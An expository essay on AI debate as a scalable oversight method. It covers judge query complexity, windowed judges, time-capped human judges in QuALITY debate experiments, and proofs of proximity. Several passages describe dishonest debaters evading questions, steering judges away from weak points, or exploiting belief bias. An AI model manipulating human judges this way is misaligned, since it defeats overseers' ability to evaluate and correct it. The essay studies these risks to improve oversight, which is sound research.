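*Debate is efficient with your time*, the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, uses a finer unit, the number of bits the judge looks up. The debaters write their statements in bits (0s and 1s). The judge may look up any bit of the input or the debate, and can choose where to look next based on the bits already read. Debate Query Complexity (DQC) is the smallest number of bits a judge needs to look up in the worst case to decide the question correctly, given the best possible debate format. The honest side must be able to win against any opponent. The debate can be any length, because DQC counts only the bits the judge reads.

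The main upper bound again uses cross-examination. Any yes-or-no question about inputs of a fixed length can be turned into a circuit, which is a network of gates that each take in two bits and put out one. An AND gate, for instance, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is the number of gates.

Suppose the circuit has eight gates and Alice claims that its final output is 0.

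1. Alice writes down the output of all eight gates.
2. Bob names one gate where he says she went wrong. Three bits are enough to name one gate out of eight.
3. The judge reads those three bits, then looks up the output that Alice gave for the gate and the gate's two inputs.

If Bob names an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0, and Alice has written 1 as its output, the judge can see that she is wrong. Getting every gate right would not help Alice if the true answer is 1, because the last gate would then show 1 and Bob would win by pointing to it. The judge reads six bits, three to locate the gate and three to check it. In general, naming a gate takes log(size) bits, so the DQC of a question is at most log(size) + 3.

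Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a method that suits shallow circuits. The debaters start at the final gate and work backwards, taking turns to point to the input that supports their side, until they reach a bit of the original input. The judge follows the whole path and checks that bit. The judge makes one more query than the circuit's depth, which is the number of gates on its longest path. If a circuit has a million inputs and a depth of 20, the judge reads 21 bits. But a circuit can be a million gates deep, and then the judge would have to read about a million bits, whereas the number read in cross-examination depends only on the circuit's size.

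Some questions also require a minimum number of queries. The judge's first query is always to the same place. The second can be to either of two places, depending on whether the first bit was 0 or 1, and the third to any of four. A judge who makes ℓ queries can therefore visit at most 2^ℓ − 1 different places across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any bit of the input, as it does when the question is whether the number of 1s is odd, the judge must look at every input bit in at least one possible debate. Otherwise, changing a bit the judge never looks at could change the right answer without changing the judge's decision. So 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least *n*, and ℓ must be greater than log *n*.

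Choosing places at random hardly helps. For such questions, a judge who does so and may be wrong one third of the time still needs at least log *n* − 3 queries. The proof takes two inputs that differ in one bit and have opposite answers, then constructs a single debate that could occur on either. Each side argues honestly for the input on which it is right. The judge can tell the two inputs apart only by reading the input bit that differs.

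### From a polynomial-time judge to a few dozen bits

Cross-examination can also replace the polynomial-time judge in the 2018 theorem. Alice and Bob first hold the ordinary debate. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, how that judge would have reached a verdict, Bob points to one gate, and a second judge checks only that gate. The first judge's computation fits in a circuit of polynomial size, and the logarithm of a polynomial such as *n*³ is only 3 log *n*, so the second judge needs a number of queries proportional to log *n*, written O(log *n*).

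Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that O(log *n*) queries capture exactly the class PSPACE/poly. The suffix "/poly" means that the algorithm gets extra information, called advice, which is the same for all inputs of a given length. Its length may grow only polynomially with the length of the input.

The argument uses advice because a limit on the number of queries does not limit the computation needed to choose them. If a judge makes *a* log *n* queries for some fixed *a*, those queries can fall in fewer than *n*ᵃ places. A table of polynomial length can then list where to look after each possible series of answers, and which verdict to give at the end. Dropping the rounds that the judge never reads cuts the debate to polynomial length. With the table as advice, an ordinary polynomial-time debate can settle the question. But there may be no single program that produces the right table for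 every input length.

A human playing the polynomial-time judge of 2018 must carry out the whole checking procedure, which might involve hundreds of halvings. Under the 2026 theorem, the debaters can do that work too, leaving the human one tiny step. A person far weaker than a polynomial-time algorithm could therefore be a sufficient judge, provided that someone else builds the debate format and the debaters play it optimally.

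### Twenty queries for a million bits

For an input of one million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries at around 20 "regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. Twenty is the minimum for a question that depends on every bit, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The number their theorem guarantees to be enough is higher and depends on the circuit.

| Gates in the circuit | Bits that name the disputed gate | Bits for the check | Total queries, at most |
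|---|---|---|---|
| *n* (1 million) | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| *n*² (1 trillion) | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| *n*³ (1 million trillion) | 60 | 3 | 63 |

The true number of queries may be closer to 20 even for difficult problems. Proving that some problem in NP needs at least log *n* + 6 queries, or 26 for a million bits, would also prove that it requires circuits of at least 8*n* gates. The best such bound the 2026 paper cites is about 5*n*, so complexity theorists would need a breakthrough to rule out a number near 20.

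Most of the computation falls to the debaters, since Alice has to write down an output for every gate. At a billion outputs a second, she needs about 17 minutes for a trillion gates and more than 30 years for a million trillion. Between those two sizes, the judge's queries increase from 43 to 63.

In the first row of the table, 20 of the 23 queries only read which gate Bob means. If his message were shown as an ordinary number, such as "gate 734,211", a person could read it in a second or two. The other three queries fetch the values for a check that a child could learn to do. If the interface opened the right place automatically, a person might finish all 23 queries in a few seconds. Someone who had to find the gate in a printed list of a million values would need longer, but the DQC would be the same.

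The query in the caffeine example was a request for an expert's opinion and took half an hour. A query in the 2026 paper is a look at one bit. Both papers report small numbers of queries, but converting those numbers into minutes requires knowing what the person has to do for each query. The 2026 paper lists how questions to a human oracle would fit into the total as an open problem. It also leaves open whether debates between language models would show the logarithmic growth the theory predicts, and what happens if the debaters have limited computing power or cannot inspect how the judge works.

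### Judges who follow three statements at a time

A debate might also be too long for a person to follow even if each step is easy. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. They noted that debates with such a judge can still solve every problem in PSPACE if each statement has polynomial length.

The earlier debate about the primes below 16 shows how this is possible. Alice had claimed that there were three primes from 8 to 15. The next three statements were, in effect:

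1. Alice: there is one from 8 to 11 and there are two from 12 to 15.
2. Bob: I dispute the range from 12 to 15.
3. Alice: there is one from 12 to 13 and there is one from 14 to 15.

The judge can see that Alice's new counts add up to the two she claimed for the disputed range. The window then moves to her latest split, Bob's next choice and the split after that. The judge never needs the opening claim again and only has to remember whether any check has failed. In other debates, a later check may depend on something from much earlier, so the debaters have to repeat it in each statement.

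This is consistent with the result of Chandra and colleagues that a judge with very brief notes gains nothing from debate, because the sliding window limits the number of statements but not their length. If a snapshot of a computation takes a million symbols, a judge with a window of three statements may need access to several million symbols, while the judge with brief notes could not keep even one snapshot.

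For a human, the window corresponds to how much of an argument they can keep in mind. A small window does not reduce the total work, because the judge still checks every statement in turn. At 90 seconds per check, a debate of 100 statements would take over two hours, even though the judge would never have to consider more than three statements at once.

Irving and colleagues wrote that windowed judging "feels less natural" and that human judges restricted to windows might be weaker or make more mistakes. They also gave the example of a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference, but it still contains technical terms the judge does not know. A person might be able to check the logic without understanding the terms, or might miss a flaw that an expert would see immediately. In the theory,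 checking the inference is one simple step either way.

### What a limit in seconds restricts

A limit in seconds is closest to a limit on the judge's total running time, which the 2018 theorem bounds, although the theorem is about how that time grows. The limit affects the other measures less directly.

| Theoretical measure | Counterpart in a person | Effect of a 90-second limit |
|---|---|---|
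| Judge's running time | Total minutes | Limits it directly |
| Bits looked up | Amount of text read | Limits it through reading speed |
| Queries to a human oracle | Number of judgements | Allows many quick judgements or one slow one, and cuts off any that take longer |
| Window of statements | Length of argument held in mind | Does not limit it |

After the number of consultations, the amount of text the judge reads is arguably the next best measure. When Barnes and colleagues explain why ambiguity is a problem, they say that the length of text a judge can read determines which problems an ordinary debate can settle. In the halving method, Alice has to tell the judge what state the computation is in. If a full description is too long for the judge to read, she has to abbreviate, and a dishonest Alice can later choose whichever meaning suits her. Barnes and colleagues also set a practical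 target of more than 90% correct decisions, with the judge taking at most 10 minutes to read a debate and decide. They do not derive the 10-minute limit from the theorem.

The researchers' experience suggests that judges are often limited by something other than time. In early trials with free-form debates, they found that even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour could not reliably pick the right answer. Dishonest debaters avoided questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. The researchers then changed the rules so that the verdict depended on one narrow claim, and limited each argument to 250 characters. They give no accuracy figures for these trials, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the theory. Cross-examination saves the judge time by directing attention to the right place, and an hour may not be enough without that direction.

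A time limit can also worsen the judgement that the debate relies on. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a debate should give AI systems the same incentives in training as unlimited human judgement would. The model achieves this by asking a person very few questions and assuming that the answers are as good as the person can make them. In the caffeine example, a limit of 90 seconds would still let the expert answer one question. But the expert would have read only a fraction of the disputed study, and might well give a different answer than they would after half an hour. The 2023 paper allows for answers that vary at random, but leaves open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions.

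To test doubly-efficient debate, an experimenter would therefore limit the number of disputed steps a judge may examine and let the judge take as long as necessary over each. To test the 2026 theorem, the experimenter would limit how much of the debate and the source text the judge may open. In either experiment, the experimenter would need to time the judge only to find out how many minutes a query takes.

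## What a time cap limits in a human reader

The effect of a 90-second limit depends on what the judge must do in that time. If the limit covers only searching the source text, it restricts how much judges can find out for themselves. If it also covers reading the debate, judges may not finish the arguments, and a poor result could mean only that they had too little time to read.

A cap's effect also depends on what happens when time runs out. The judge might have to guess, might forfeit the question, or might get a moment to decide. It depends too on whether the cap is binding, meaning that it stops judges before they would have stopped by themselves.

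### What the clock covers

In the timed check for QuALITY, Pang and colleagues let workers read the question and its four options without a time limit before the 45 seconds began. Workers got 48.2% right on average, but accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search.

For their 90-second study, Parrish and colleagues used stories and questions from a draft of QuALITY, but kept only the right option and a wrong one that earlier readers had found tempting. For each question, one of fourteen experienced writers argued for the right option and another for the wrong one. They wrote at most 500 characters per argument and supported it with one to three quotations from the story, called snippets.

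The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked before starting the clock. The whole story then appeared, with any snippets and arguments they were meant to see. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the story. After 90 seconds all of it disappeared, and they had 30 more seconds to choose an option. They could also answer sooner. If they never answered, Parrish and colleagues marked the question wrong.

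The time limit covered the story and the debate together, but not the question or the final choice. Each judge worked under three conditions at different times and never saw the same question twice.

| What the judge saw | Correct answers | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5% to 70.2% | 69 seconds |
| Story and snippets | 72.3% to 74.0% | 54 seconds |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 67.7% to 71.7% | 57 seconds |

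The ranges cover three groups of questions, which differ in whether the wrong option had tempted hurried readers, careful readers or both. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In every group, judges did best when they saw the snippets without the arguments, even though half of the snippets came from someone defending the wrong answer.

### Whether 90 seconds was binding

With arguments on the screen, half of the judgements took less than 57 seconds, so the cap seems loose. Workers who spent longer on average were no more accurate, but this compares different people, so it doesn't show how more time would affect any one worker's accuracy.

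Parrish and colleagues tested the cap more directly by changing it in pilot rounds with a smaller group of judges. They began with 60 seconds, which several judges who had arguments to read complained was too short. They allowed 90 seconds for half of the questions in the second round and 120 seconds for half in the third. Accuracy hardly changed, and was if anything slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. The small gains from longer limits were mostly among judges who saw only the story. The researchers concluded that a lack of time to read the arguments was probably not what held judges back.

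The pilots covered only a narrow range of time caps, though. A 5,000-word story takes about 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so even the longest cap, 120 seconds, allowed only about a tenth of the time needed. Parrish and colleagues considered that this might still be too short. People who read the whole text do far better, so time must start to matter somewhere between 2 and 20 minutes.

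A cap can also affect judges who never reach it. Someone who knows there is no time to read the story will search for a keyword instead and answer after a minute, whether or not they find anything. Without the cap, the same person might have read the story. So the median times show that most judges finished what they had chosen to do, but they might have chosen differently with more time.

The pay gave judges another reason to stop early, as long as more questions were available. They received $0.15 per question and a further $0.40 if they were right, so a judge with 65% accuracy earned about 41 cents a question. If this judge answered after 57 of the 90 seconds and went straight on to the next question, they would earn about 24 cents in the 33 seconds saved. Using that time on the first question would add only 14 cents, even if it raised accuracy to 100%. If reading each question beforehand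 took half a minute, the judge would still earn more by moving on, about 16 cents.

Psychologists call this opportunity-cost time pressure, which can exist without a deadline because time spent on one decision can't be spent on another. In the experiments in *When time is money*, people generally adapted well to such pressure, but they earned less when they aimed for accuracy than when they aimed to save effort. The judges in the 90-second study had a reason to be careful, because Parrish and colleagues mixed in easy test questions and dropped workers who failed too many. The median worker got 88.9% of these right, so most were evidently trying. But a worker trying to earn a good hourly wage could still leave a hard question half examined.

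### The reading budget

One question in the study asks what showed the humility of Si, a space pilot. The correct answer is that he did not realise people in a smart bar would consider him a celebrity. The incorrect answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. Each side has an argument and three snippets. Their word counts give the following budget.

| Material | Words | Reading time at 250 words a minute |
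|---|---|---|
| The two arguments | 168 | 40 seconds |
| Their six snippets | 197 | 47 seconds |
| Arguments and snippets together | 365 | 88 seconds |
| A whole story of typical length | about 5,000 | 20 minutes |

A judge who read the debate once from start to finish would have two seconds left for the story and no time to think. Even that would require reading fairly fast. *Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009) cites earlier research that put normal reading speed at about 225 words a minute. At that speed, the debate about Si takes 97 seconds to read, which is longer than the cap.

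The example is close to what the rules generally allowed. The 250-character limit applied to each snippet separately, and arguments averaged 2.4 snippets. Two arguments of the maximum length, each with 2.4 snippets of the maximum length, total 2,200 characters, or about 370 words. Many debates were probably shorter, since writers did not have to use all the space.

Parrish and colleagues set the character limits partly so that judges could read the arguments in time. By this calculation, judges had just about enough time if they did nothing else. But judges who saw only the story could spend all 90 seconds searching it. Adding a debate under the same cap therefore gave judges more information but less time to search the story themselves, and the experiment measured the combined effect.

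The recorded times suggest that many judges dealt with this by not reading everything. The arguments about Si take 40 seconds to read, yet adding arguments raised the median time by only 3 seconds. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 51 said they had used the arguments, 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading, and the rest gave other answers. Workers who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not, but there was no such difference between workers who said they read the arguments and those who did not.

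A test of debate should give judges ample time for the arguments but too little to settle the question alone. The 90-second cap did nearly the opposite, since judges with only the story still did clearly better than chance, while judges with a debate barely had time to read it once. The judge in the 2018 theorem avoids this problem because it always has time to finish its check.

### Five minutes per judgement

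Parrish and colleagues gave judges much more time in their next study. They also added a second turn, in which new writers replied to the original arguments, in case debate helps only when each side can point out the other's mistakes.

Parrish and colleagues set the time limit using a pilot with 32 freelance judges. The judges made a first judgement from the arguments and snippets, or from the snippets alone, and a second after seeing the replies. For these two judgements they had no time limit and no access to the story. They could then consult the story for up to five minutes before making a third judgement. The researchers kept the 16 judges who did best on the third judgement and used their times to set the cap.

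| Judgement in the pilot | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, without the story | 49 seconds | 73 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Second, with the replies added | 35 seconds | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Third, with the story | 54 seconds | 117 seconds | 195 seconds |

The third quartile was 101 seconds, so a quarter of judgements took longer. Parrish and colleagues added the 101 seconds for the first arguments to the 195 seconds for the story and rounded the total, 296 seconds, up to five minutes. In the main experiment, judges had five minutes for their first judgement and another five after the second turn.

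The pilot also gives some idea of how tight the earlier cap was. Its judges were able and read at their own pace, yet at least a quarter of their first judgements took more than 90 seconds, even with no story to search. The share would probably be higher for judges who saw full arguments, since the pilot times include people who saw only snippets.

The five-minute cap probably did not constrain most judgements. The median times for the first arguments and for the story add up to a little over three minutes. Adding the two third quartiles does not show what share of judgements would need more than their total, because someone who is slow with the arguments may be quick with the story. Parrish and colleagues do not report how long judges took in the main experiment. The cap still prevented judges from reading everything. At 250 words a minute, a person could read 2,500 words over both judgements,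 or half a typical story, even if they spent no time on the debate.

Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. Under the first bonus scheme, judges could expect to earn more by abstaining unless they were at least 60% sure. Parrish and colleagues then raised this threshold to 75% because judges had been more confident than expected. All judges saw the story and the snippets, and the study compared those who also saw arguments with those who did not.

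| Abstaining pays below | Judgement | Without arguments: right / wrong | With arguments: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | First | 74.8% / 17.1% | 72.8% / 20.4% |
| 60% sure | Second | 74.8% / 17.5% | 72.2% / 20.7% |
| 75% sure | First | 63.3% / 13.7% | 60.6% / 13.3% |
| 75% sure | Second | 66.7% / 13.7% | 64.7% / 13.3% |

Neither the arguments nor the replies made a statistically significant difference to accuracy under either scheme. Under the first scheme, judges with arguments erred about three percentage points more often than judges without them. Excluding abstentions, about 78% of judgements were right with arguments and 81% without.

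So the arguments did not help even when judges had time to read them. This counts against the idea that the 90-second judges would have benefited from the debate if they had been able to finish it. The evidence is indirect, because the second study also used different judges and recruited and paid them differently, and nobody has given the same judges the same debates under both caps.

### Why a hurried reader is not a reader stopped early

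Human judges with a time limit don't work like an algorithm stopped partway, which has done only the first part of its work. A judge who worked that way would read the first 375 words of the story in 90 seconds and answer from those. Psychologists have studied in some detail what people do instead.

Duggan and Payne gave 32 students two *Scientific American* articles of a little over 3,000 words, with a bit more than five minutes for each. The students could skim one article freely. They saw only half of the other and had to read that half straight through at their normal speed. They then judged whether statements agreed with the article. After skimming, they did better on statements of the main ideas, but no better on minor details or on statements they could only infer from the article. Skimming also made them more likely to answer "true", whether the statement was true or false.

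In a second experiment, eye tracking showed that skimmers spent longer on early pages, the tops of pages and the first halves of paragraphs. Duggan and Payne suggest that skimmers read a passage until it offers too little new information, then jump to the start of the next. Skimming worked about as well as reading one half of every paragraph, so the benefit may come mostly from spreading attention across the text. But *Skim reading by satisficing*, their later analysis of the same eye movements, found that skimmers could direct their attention to the most important information and remembered more as a result.

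Skimming gives a reader the gist, which is often not enough to answer QuALITY questions. People who had read the full texts rated the questions that most hurried readers got wrong. They judged that 81% required at least a long paragraph or two of context, and that about a quarter required a third of the text or more. A time-capped judge may therefore have a fair idea of the whole story and still lack the one inference the debaters disagree about.

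Time pressure also changes how people choose between options. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) first simulated ten ways of choosing on a computer. (This is John Payne, not Duggan's co-author Stephen Payne.) They broke each method into elementary operations, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and represented time pressure as a limit on the number of operations.

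Suppose someone has to choose among eight flats. The most thorough method is to score the first flat on price, size, location and everything else, weight each score by its importance, add them up, and move on to the second flat. A person who has to stop halfway has scored four flats and knows nothing about the rest. A quicker method, called elimination by aspects, is to compare all eight flats on the most important attribute, reject any that fall below some standard, and repeat with the next attribute. A person who has to stop halfway through this method still has a shortlist.

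Payne and colleagues scored accuracy on a scale where 1 is the thorough method's choice with unlimited time and 0 is a random choice. When they allowed at most 50 operations, the thorough method's score fell from 1 to about 0.2 in one kind of problem. Under the same limit, elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56 on average, and it was the most accurate of the ten methods in three of the four kinds of problem.

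They then tested whether people switch methods in this way. Sixteen students chose among gambles whose payoffs and probabilities were hidden behind boxes on a screen, which they opened with a mouse. With a limit of 15 seconds, the students opened an average of 17 boxes per problem instead of 35, and spent less time on each. They spent a larger share of their time on the most likely outcome. They also tended to compare all the gambles on one outcome before going on to the next, as elimination by aspects does, though this shift was small and only marginally significant. Ten other students, who had 25 seconds, also worked faster, but showed little sign of concentrating on the most important information and none of changing their method. Payne and colleagues inferred that people under time pressure first speed up, then leave things out, and change their method only when those are not enough.

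If judges of debates respond in the same way, they read faster under a generous cap and skip parts of the debate under a tighter one. Under a very tight cap, they might decide on some other basis, such as which side looks better supported. There are hints of this in the 90-second study. When arguments were present, each additional snippet made judges about four percentage points more likely to choose an option, and every ten extra words of argument added about one point. But the cap may not be the cause, because several judges in the pilot for the five-minute study also said afterward that they had chosen the more detailed answer, and they had no time limit for reading the arguments.

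Human judges are also prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" sounds fine to many people because its conclusion is true, but it is invalid. Irving and colleagues feared that a debater could exploit this bias by opening with a falsehood that the judge already believes. If reasoning carefully takes longer than relying on belief, a time limit should make the bias worse.

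Experiments disagree about whether time pressure influences belief bias. Irving and colleagues cite two papers that found an influence and one that did not. The one that did not, *Reasoning under time pressure* by Evans, Handley and Bacon, found that people drew fewer conclusions from statements they disbelieved, whether or not the conclusions followed, but that haste did not strengthen this effect. A later paper, *The SDT model of belief bias* by Trippas, Handley and Verde, found that the believability of a conclusion affected how accurately people assessed complicated arguments, and that this effect disappeared under time pressure. This may be because people examine a conclusion more closely when they find it hard to believe, but have no time to do so when hurried.

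An experimenter therefore cannot assume that a time cap makes judges either more or less prejudiced. The cap's effect on prejudice may have mattered little in the two studies by Parrish and colleagues, because few people have firm beliefs about the characters in an obscure science fiction story. It could matter much more in a debate about medicine or politics.

### Algorithms also adapt to their budgets

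A capped human still has something in common with a time-limited algorithm, because people who change their method when time is short are doing what a sensible algorithm designer would do. The judge in the 2018 theorem is a procedure written for the time available, not an exponential-time procedure cut off after a polynomial number of steps. In the debate about primes, for instance, it never attempts the full count. Elimination by aspects is also an algorithm, and a programmer limited to 50 operations would often do best to choose it.

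A time cap does not by itself determine a person's ability, because people can get better at working under it. The students in the 15-second experiment were less accurate under time pressure at first, but in the second half of the session they did about as well as without it. The timed readers of QuALITY improved by 19 percentage points, although their time cap never changed.

In the theorem, the designer chooses a judge that can check the debate, whereas the workers in the 90-second study chose their own methods and earned the same bonus for a right answer however they reached it. Some learned to ignore the arguments. The QuALITY readers had no debate to judge, so they learned to find answers alone. If judges in a debate experiment adapt in the same direction, practice will make them better at the task but make their results less informative about debate.

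An experimenter could reduce this problem by teaching judges a procedure before starting the clock. For instance, judges might find the claim the debaters disagree on, open the quotation offered for it, and decide whether the quotation supports the claim. The experimenter could time this procedure in a pilot and set the cap to match. Parrish and colleagues set their five-minute cap in much the same way, but they timed whatever methods their judges happened to use.

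## Fixed time caps and polynomial bounds: the question of growth

An experimenter who times a judge's procedure and sets the cap to match still has a cap for texts of one length. The 2018 theorem concerns what happens as questions get longer. The main formal objection to treating a capped reader as a polynomial-time judge starts from this difference:

1. A polynomial bound describes how a judge's time grows over inputs of every length.
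2. A cap of 90 seconds on stories of about 5,000 words sets the time at a single length, which is compatible with any rate of growth.
3. Without a cap, a reader can finish the story in time roughly proportional to its length. The task that the cap puts out of reach is therefore already within polynomial time.
4. So the experiment compares partial reading with full reading. It does not compare what a polynomial-time judge can settle alone (P) with what it can settle by hearing a debate (PSPACE).

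### A cap at one length

Suppose an experimenter wants to extend the 90-second study to longer texts. Each of these rules agrees with the original cap.

| How the cap grows | 5,000 words | 20,000 words | 80,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 90 seconds | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |
| In proportion to the length | 90 seconds | 6 minutes | 24 minutes |
| With the square of the length | 90 seconds | 24 minutes | 6.4 hours |
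| Doubling with every 5,000 extra words | 90 seconds | 12 minutes | 34 days |

Only the last rule is exponential, yet at 20,000 words it gives the judge half as much time as the square rule. Even knowing the time cap at a second length would not reliably show which kind of growth the experimenter intended.

A cap of 90 seconds at every length satisfies the definition of polynomial time, because a constant grows no faster than any power of *n*. But the theorem allows the judge far more time than that. A judge with constant time can look at only a constant number of places, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2026 that some questions require more than log *n* looks. If the texts keep getting longer, a judge with a fixed cap will eventually be unable to decide some questions correctly, even when both debaters play optimally.

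A fixed set of questions also has no rate of growth by itself, since a computer could answer every question in QuALITY at once from a stored answer key. The same problem arises with board games. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson notes that a game must be extended to an *n* × *n* board before its complexity means anything. He is less sure about extending the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a computer from a human by conversation, because people can only converse for so long. Stories are easier to extend, since they range from a single page to several volumes.

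### Reading takes linear time

*How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that the average adult reads English silently at 260 words a minute for fiction and 238 for non-fiction. Reading time grows roughly in proportion to length. At the fiction rate, a 5,000-word story takes about 19 minutes and a 320,000-word novel about 20 hours.

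Answering a hard question might take more than one pass. A reader who compares every page with every other page makes 190 comparisons for a 20-page story and 3,160 for an 80-page story. This work grows with the square of the length, which is still polynomial. It would stop being polynomial if the reader had to do something like consider every possible combination of pages, of which there are about a million for 20 pages and 10²⁴ for 80. Nothing suggests that QuALITY questions demand this, and ordinary people with no time limit usually answer them correctly.

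Parrish and colleagues distinguished technical texts, which are difficult because they require expertise, from long texts, in which a reader could find the answer but would need a lot of time. They chose the long texts as their case study.

The objection therefore holds against the 2018 theorem, but it is much weaker against the comparison with doubly-efficient debate. The 2023 theory of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers tasks that a person could check by reading everything. Their motivating example is a language model that drafts laws or contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but it would be far too expensive for experts to read a whole contract each time they give the model feedback. With their protocols, a human rater would see only a few sentences, however long the contract was. Someone reading a story under a time limit is in a similar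 position, although the limit is on minutes rather than sentences.

### Verifiers that cannot read everything

Complexity theorists also study judges who see only part of the input. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Proximity* justifies this on practical grounds, since polynomial-time or even linear-time checking may be too slow for very large collections of data. A sublinear verifier reads only a small part of the input, and the fraction it reads shrinks as the input grows. Such a verifier resembles the capped reader more closely than the 2018 debate judge does, because that judge can always read the whole question.

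*Interactive proofs of proximity* (Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2013) began the study of proofs for such verifiers. The verifier questions a single untrusted prover, who knows the whole input, and looks up a few places in the input. Earlier researchers had already designed proofs that a verifier could check in almost linear time, as Oded Goldreich explains in comments on the paper. A verifier who cannot read the whole input has to settle for approximate answers.

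Goldreich (2026), in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*, sets out what "approximate" means. Choose a distance ε, such as 5%. An input is ε-far from having some property if one would have to change more than 5% of its positions to give it that property. The proof system must then meet two conditions:

- If the input has the property, a suitable prover can get the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3.
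- If the input is ε-far from having it, the verifier rejects with probability at least 2/3, whatever the prover does.

If the input lacks the property but is within 5% of having it, the verifier may give either answer.

With this allowance, the verifier can read much less of the text. Rothblum and colleagues found proofs for every problem in NC, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. For a text of *n* symbols, the verifier looks up roughly √*n* places and exchanges about √*n* symbols with the prover. If the text has a million symbols, that is about 1,000 of each, ignoring smaller factors. The verifier can look up fewer places if the prover sends more, as long as the product of the two numbers stays around *n*. With 100 lookups, the prover's messages would have to be about 10,000 symbols long. Goldreich adds that, under reasonable cryptographic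 assumptions, the product cannot be much smaller than *n* for some problems in NC.

### One lie on one page

Suppose a 20-page story mentions bounty hunters once, on page 13. Alice, who has no opponent, tells the judge that "the story never mentions bounty hunters".

Deleting one sentence would make her claim true, so the story is very close to having the property she claims, and a proof of proximity does not require the judge to reject a story that close. Questioning Alice doesn't help, because she can give exactly the answers an honest prover would give about a copy of the story without that sentence. The judge can find out that her claim is false only by reading page 13. A judge who opens one page at random has a 5% chance of catching her, and in a novel of 1,280 pages the chance is below 0.1%.

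If Bob is there, he can say "page 13". The judge then reads one page, whether the text has 20 pages or 1,280. If Alice's claim is true, Bob has no such page to offer and she wins.

If Alice had instead claimed that the story does mention bounty hunters, the judge would not need Bob, because Alice could show the judge the page that mentions them. An opponent is most useful when the claim is about every page.

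Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, found a similar gap in a problem about choosing between AI models. Suppose a researcher wants the more accurate of two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking a single prediction means making, purifying and imaging the proteins, which is expensive. If two provers compete and one is honest, the researcher needs only one check to pick a model whose error rate is at most slightly higher than the better model's. With a single prover, matching that accuracy would require checking almost every prediction the models could make. Canetti and colleagues also report that a company already uses a related protocol, designed for disputes about computations, to give competing parties a reason to tell the truth.

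All this depends on Bob knowing where to look. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) defines a setting in which the honest prover, like the verifier, reads only a small part of the input, while a cheating prover may know all of it. If Bob had only skimmed the story, he might never have seen page 13. The writers in the 90-second study had read each story in full, but they wrote independently and could not reply to the other side's false claims.

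### When no single page decides

Some claims remain true even if a few pages change. If 18 of 20 pages contain dialogue, "most pages contain dialogue" would still be true after seven of those 18 lost theirs. A judge can test this claim by opening pages at random.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use this idea to do without the second debater. They call a computation robust if changing a small fraction of its human judgements never changes the result. If that fraction is 1%, the judge needs to spot-check on the order of 100 judgements, with further factors in some versions of the protocol. Chen and colleagues see this as a way to avoid assuming that the two AI systems are equally able, have the right incentives, and include one that tells the truth, which may be unrealistic. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every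 computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer, as it does for the claim about bounty hunters, the judge has to check them all.

Checking quotations may not settle a question about a character's motives. Si, the space pilot from the 90-second study, decides to retire on a small income when two or three more trips might have given him a better one. Suppose Alice says he retired because he wanted little from life, and Bob says he had come to dread space. Each can quote real lines from the story. The judge can find Alice's quotation on the page and confirm that it is accurate, but this doesn't show that she is right about Si. Even if her interpretation is wrong, Bob may have no false line to point to.

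The debaters could turn the question into a count by asking how many pages fit each interpretation better. They could then divide the total in half repeatedly, as in the debate about primes. But people may disagree about many of the pages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that tiny changes in many uncertain judgements can add up to a big change in the answer. Their protocol needs a number of ratings proportional to *K*², where *K* measures how strongly the answer responds to such changes.

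We can calculate *K* for a near tie in which raters are evenly split on every page and the interpretation with more pages wins. If raters become 0.1 percentage points more likely to favour Alice on every page, her chance of winning rises by about 0.35 points in a 20-page story and 2.9 points in a 1,280-page novel. *K* is therefore about eight times as large for the novel, and *K*² about 64 times as large. The novel is also 64 times as long, so the number of ratings the debate needs grows as fast as the text, just as it would if people rated every page.

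But if one interpretation fits nearly all the pages, the count is robust and the judge can sample pages without debaters. Debate about motives is most promising when a few passages matter much more than the rest and the judge would not have found them alone. Many questions about fiction may be like this, but probably not all. About a quarter of the hardest QuALITY questions seem to require a third of the text or more. Reading a third takes about 7 minutes for a 5,000-word story and 7 hours for a 320,000-word novel. Unless the debaters can break such a question into smaller claims, the judge's time will grow in proportion to the length of the text.

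### Whether a fixed ratio is enough

One could defend timed experiments by arguing that growth is the wrong thing to care about, since judges' time and the length of texts are both limited in practice. A company that supervises an AI system wants to know whether 90 seconds with a debate can replace 20 minutes of reading, and doesn't need to know what would happen with a text of a billion words. On this view, the important quantity is the ratio of the judge's effort to the effort of doing the task in full.

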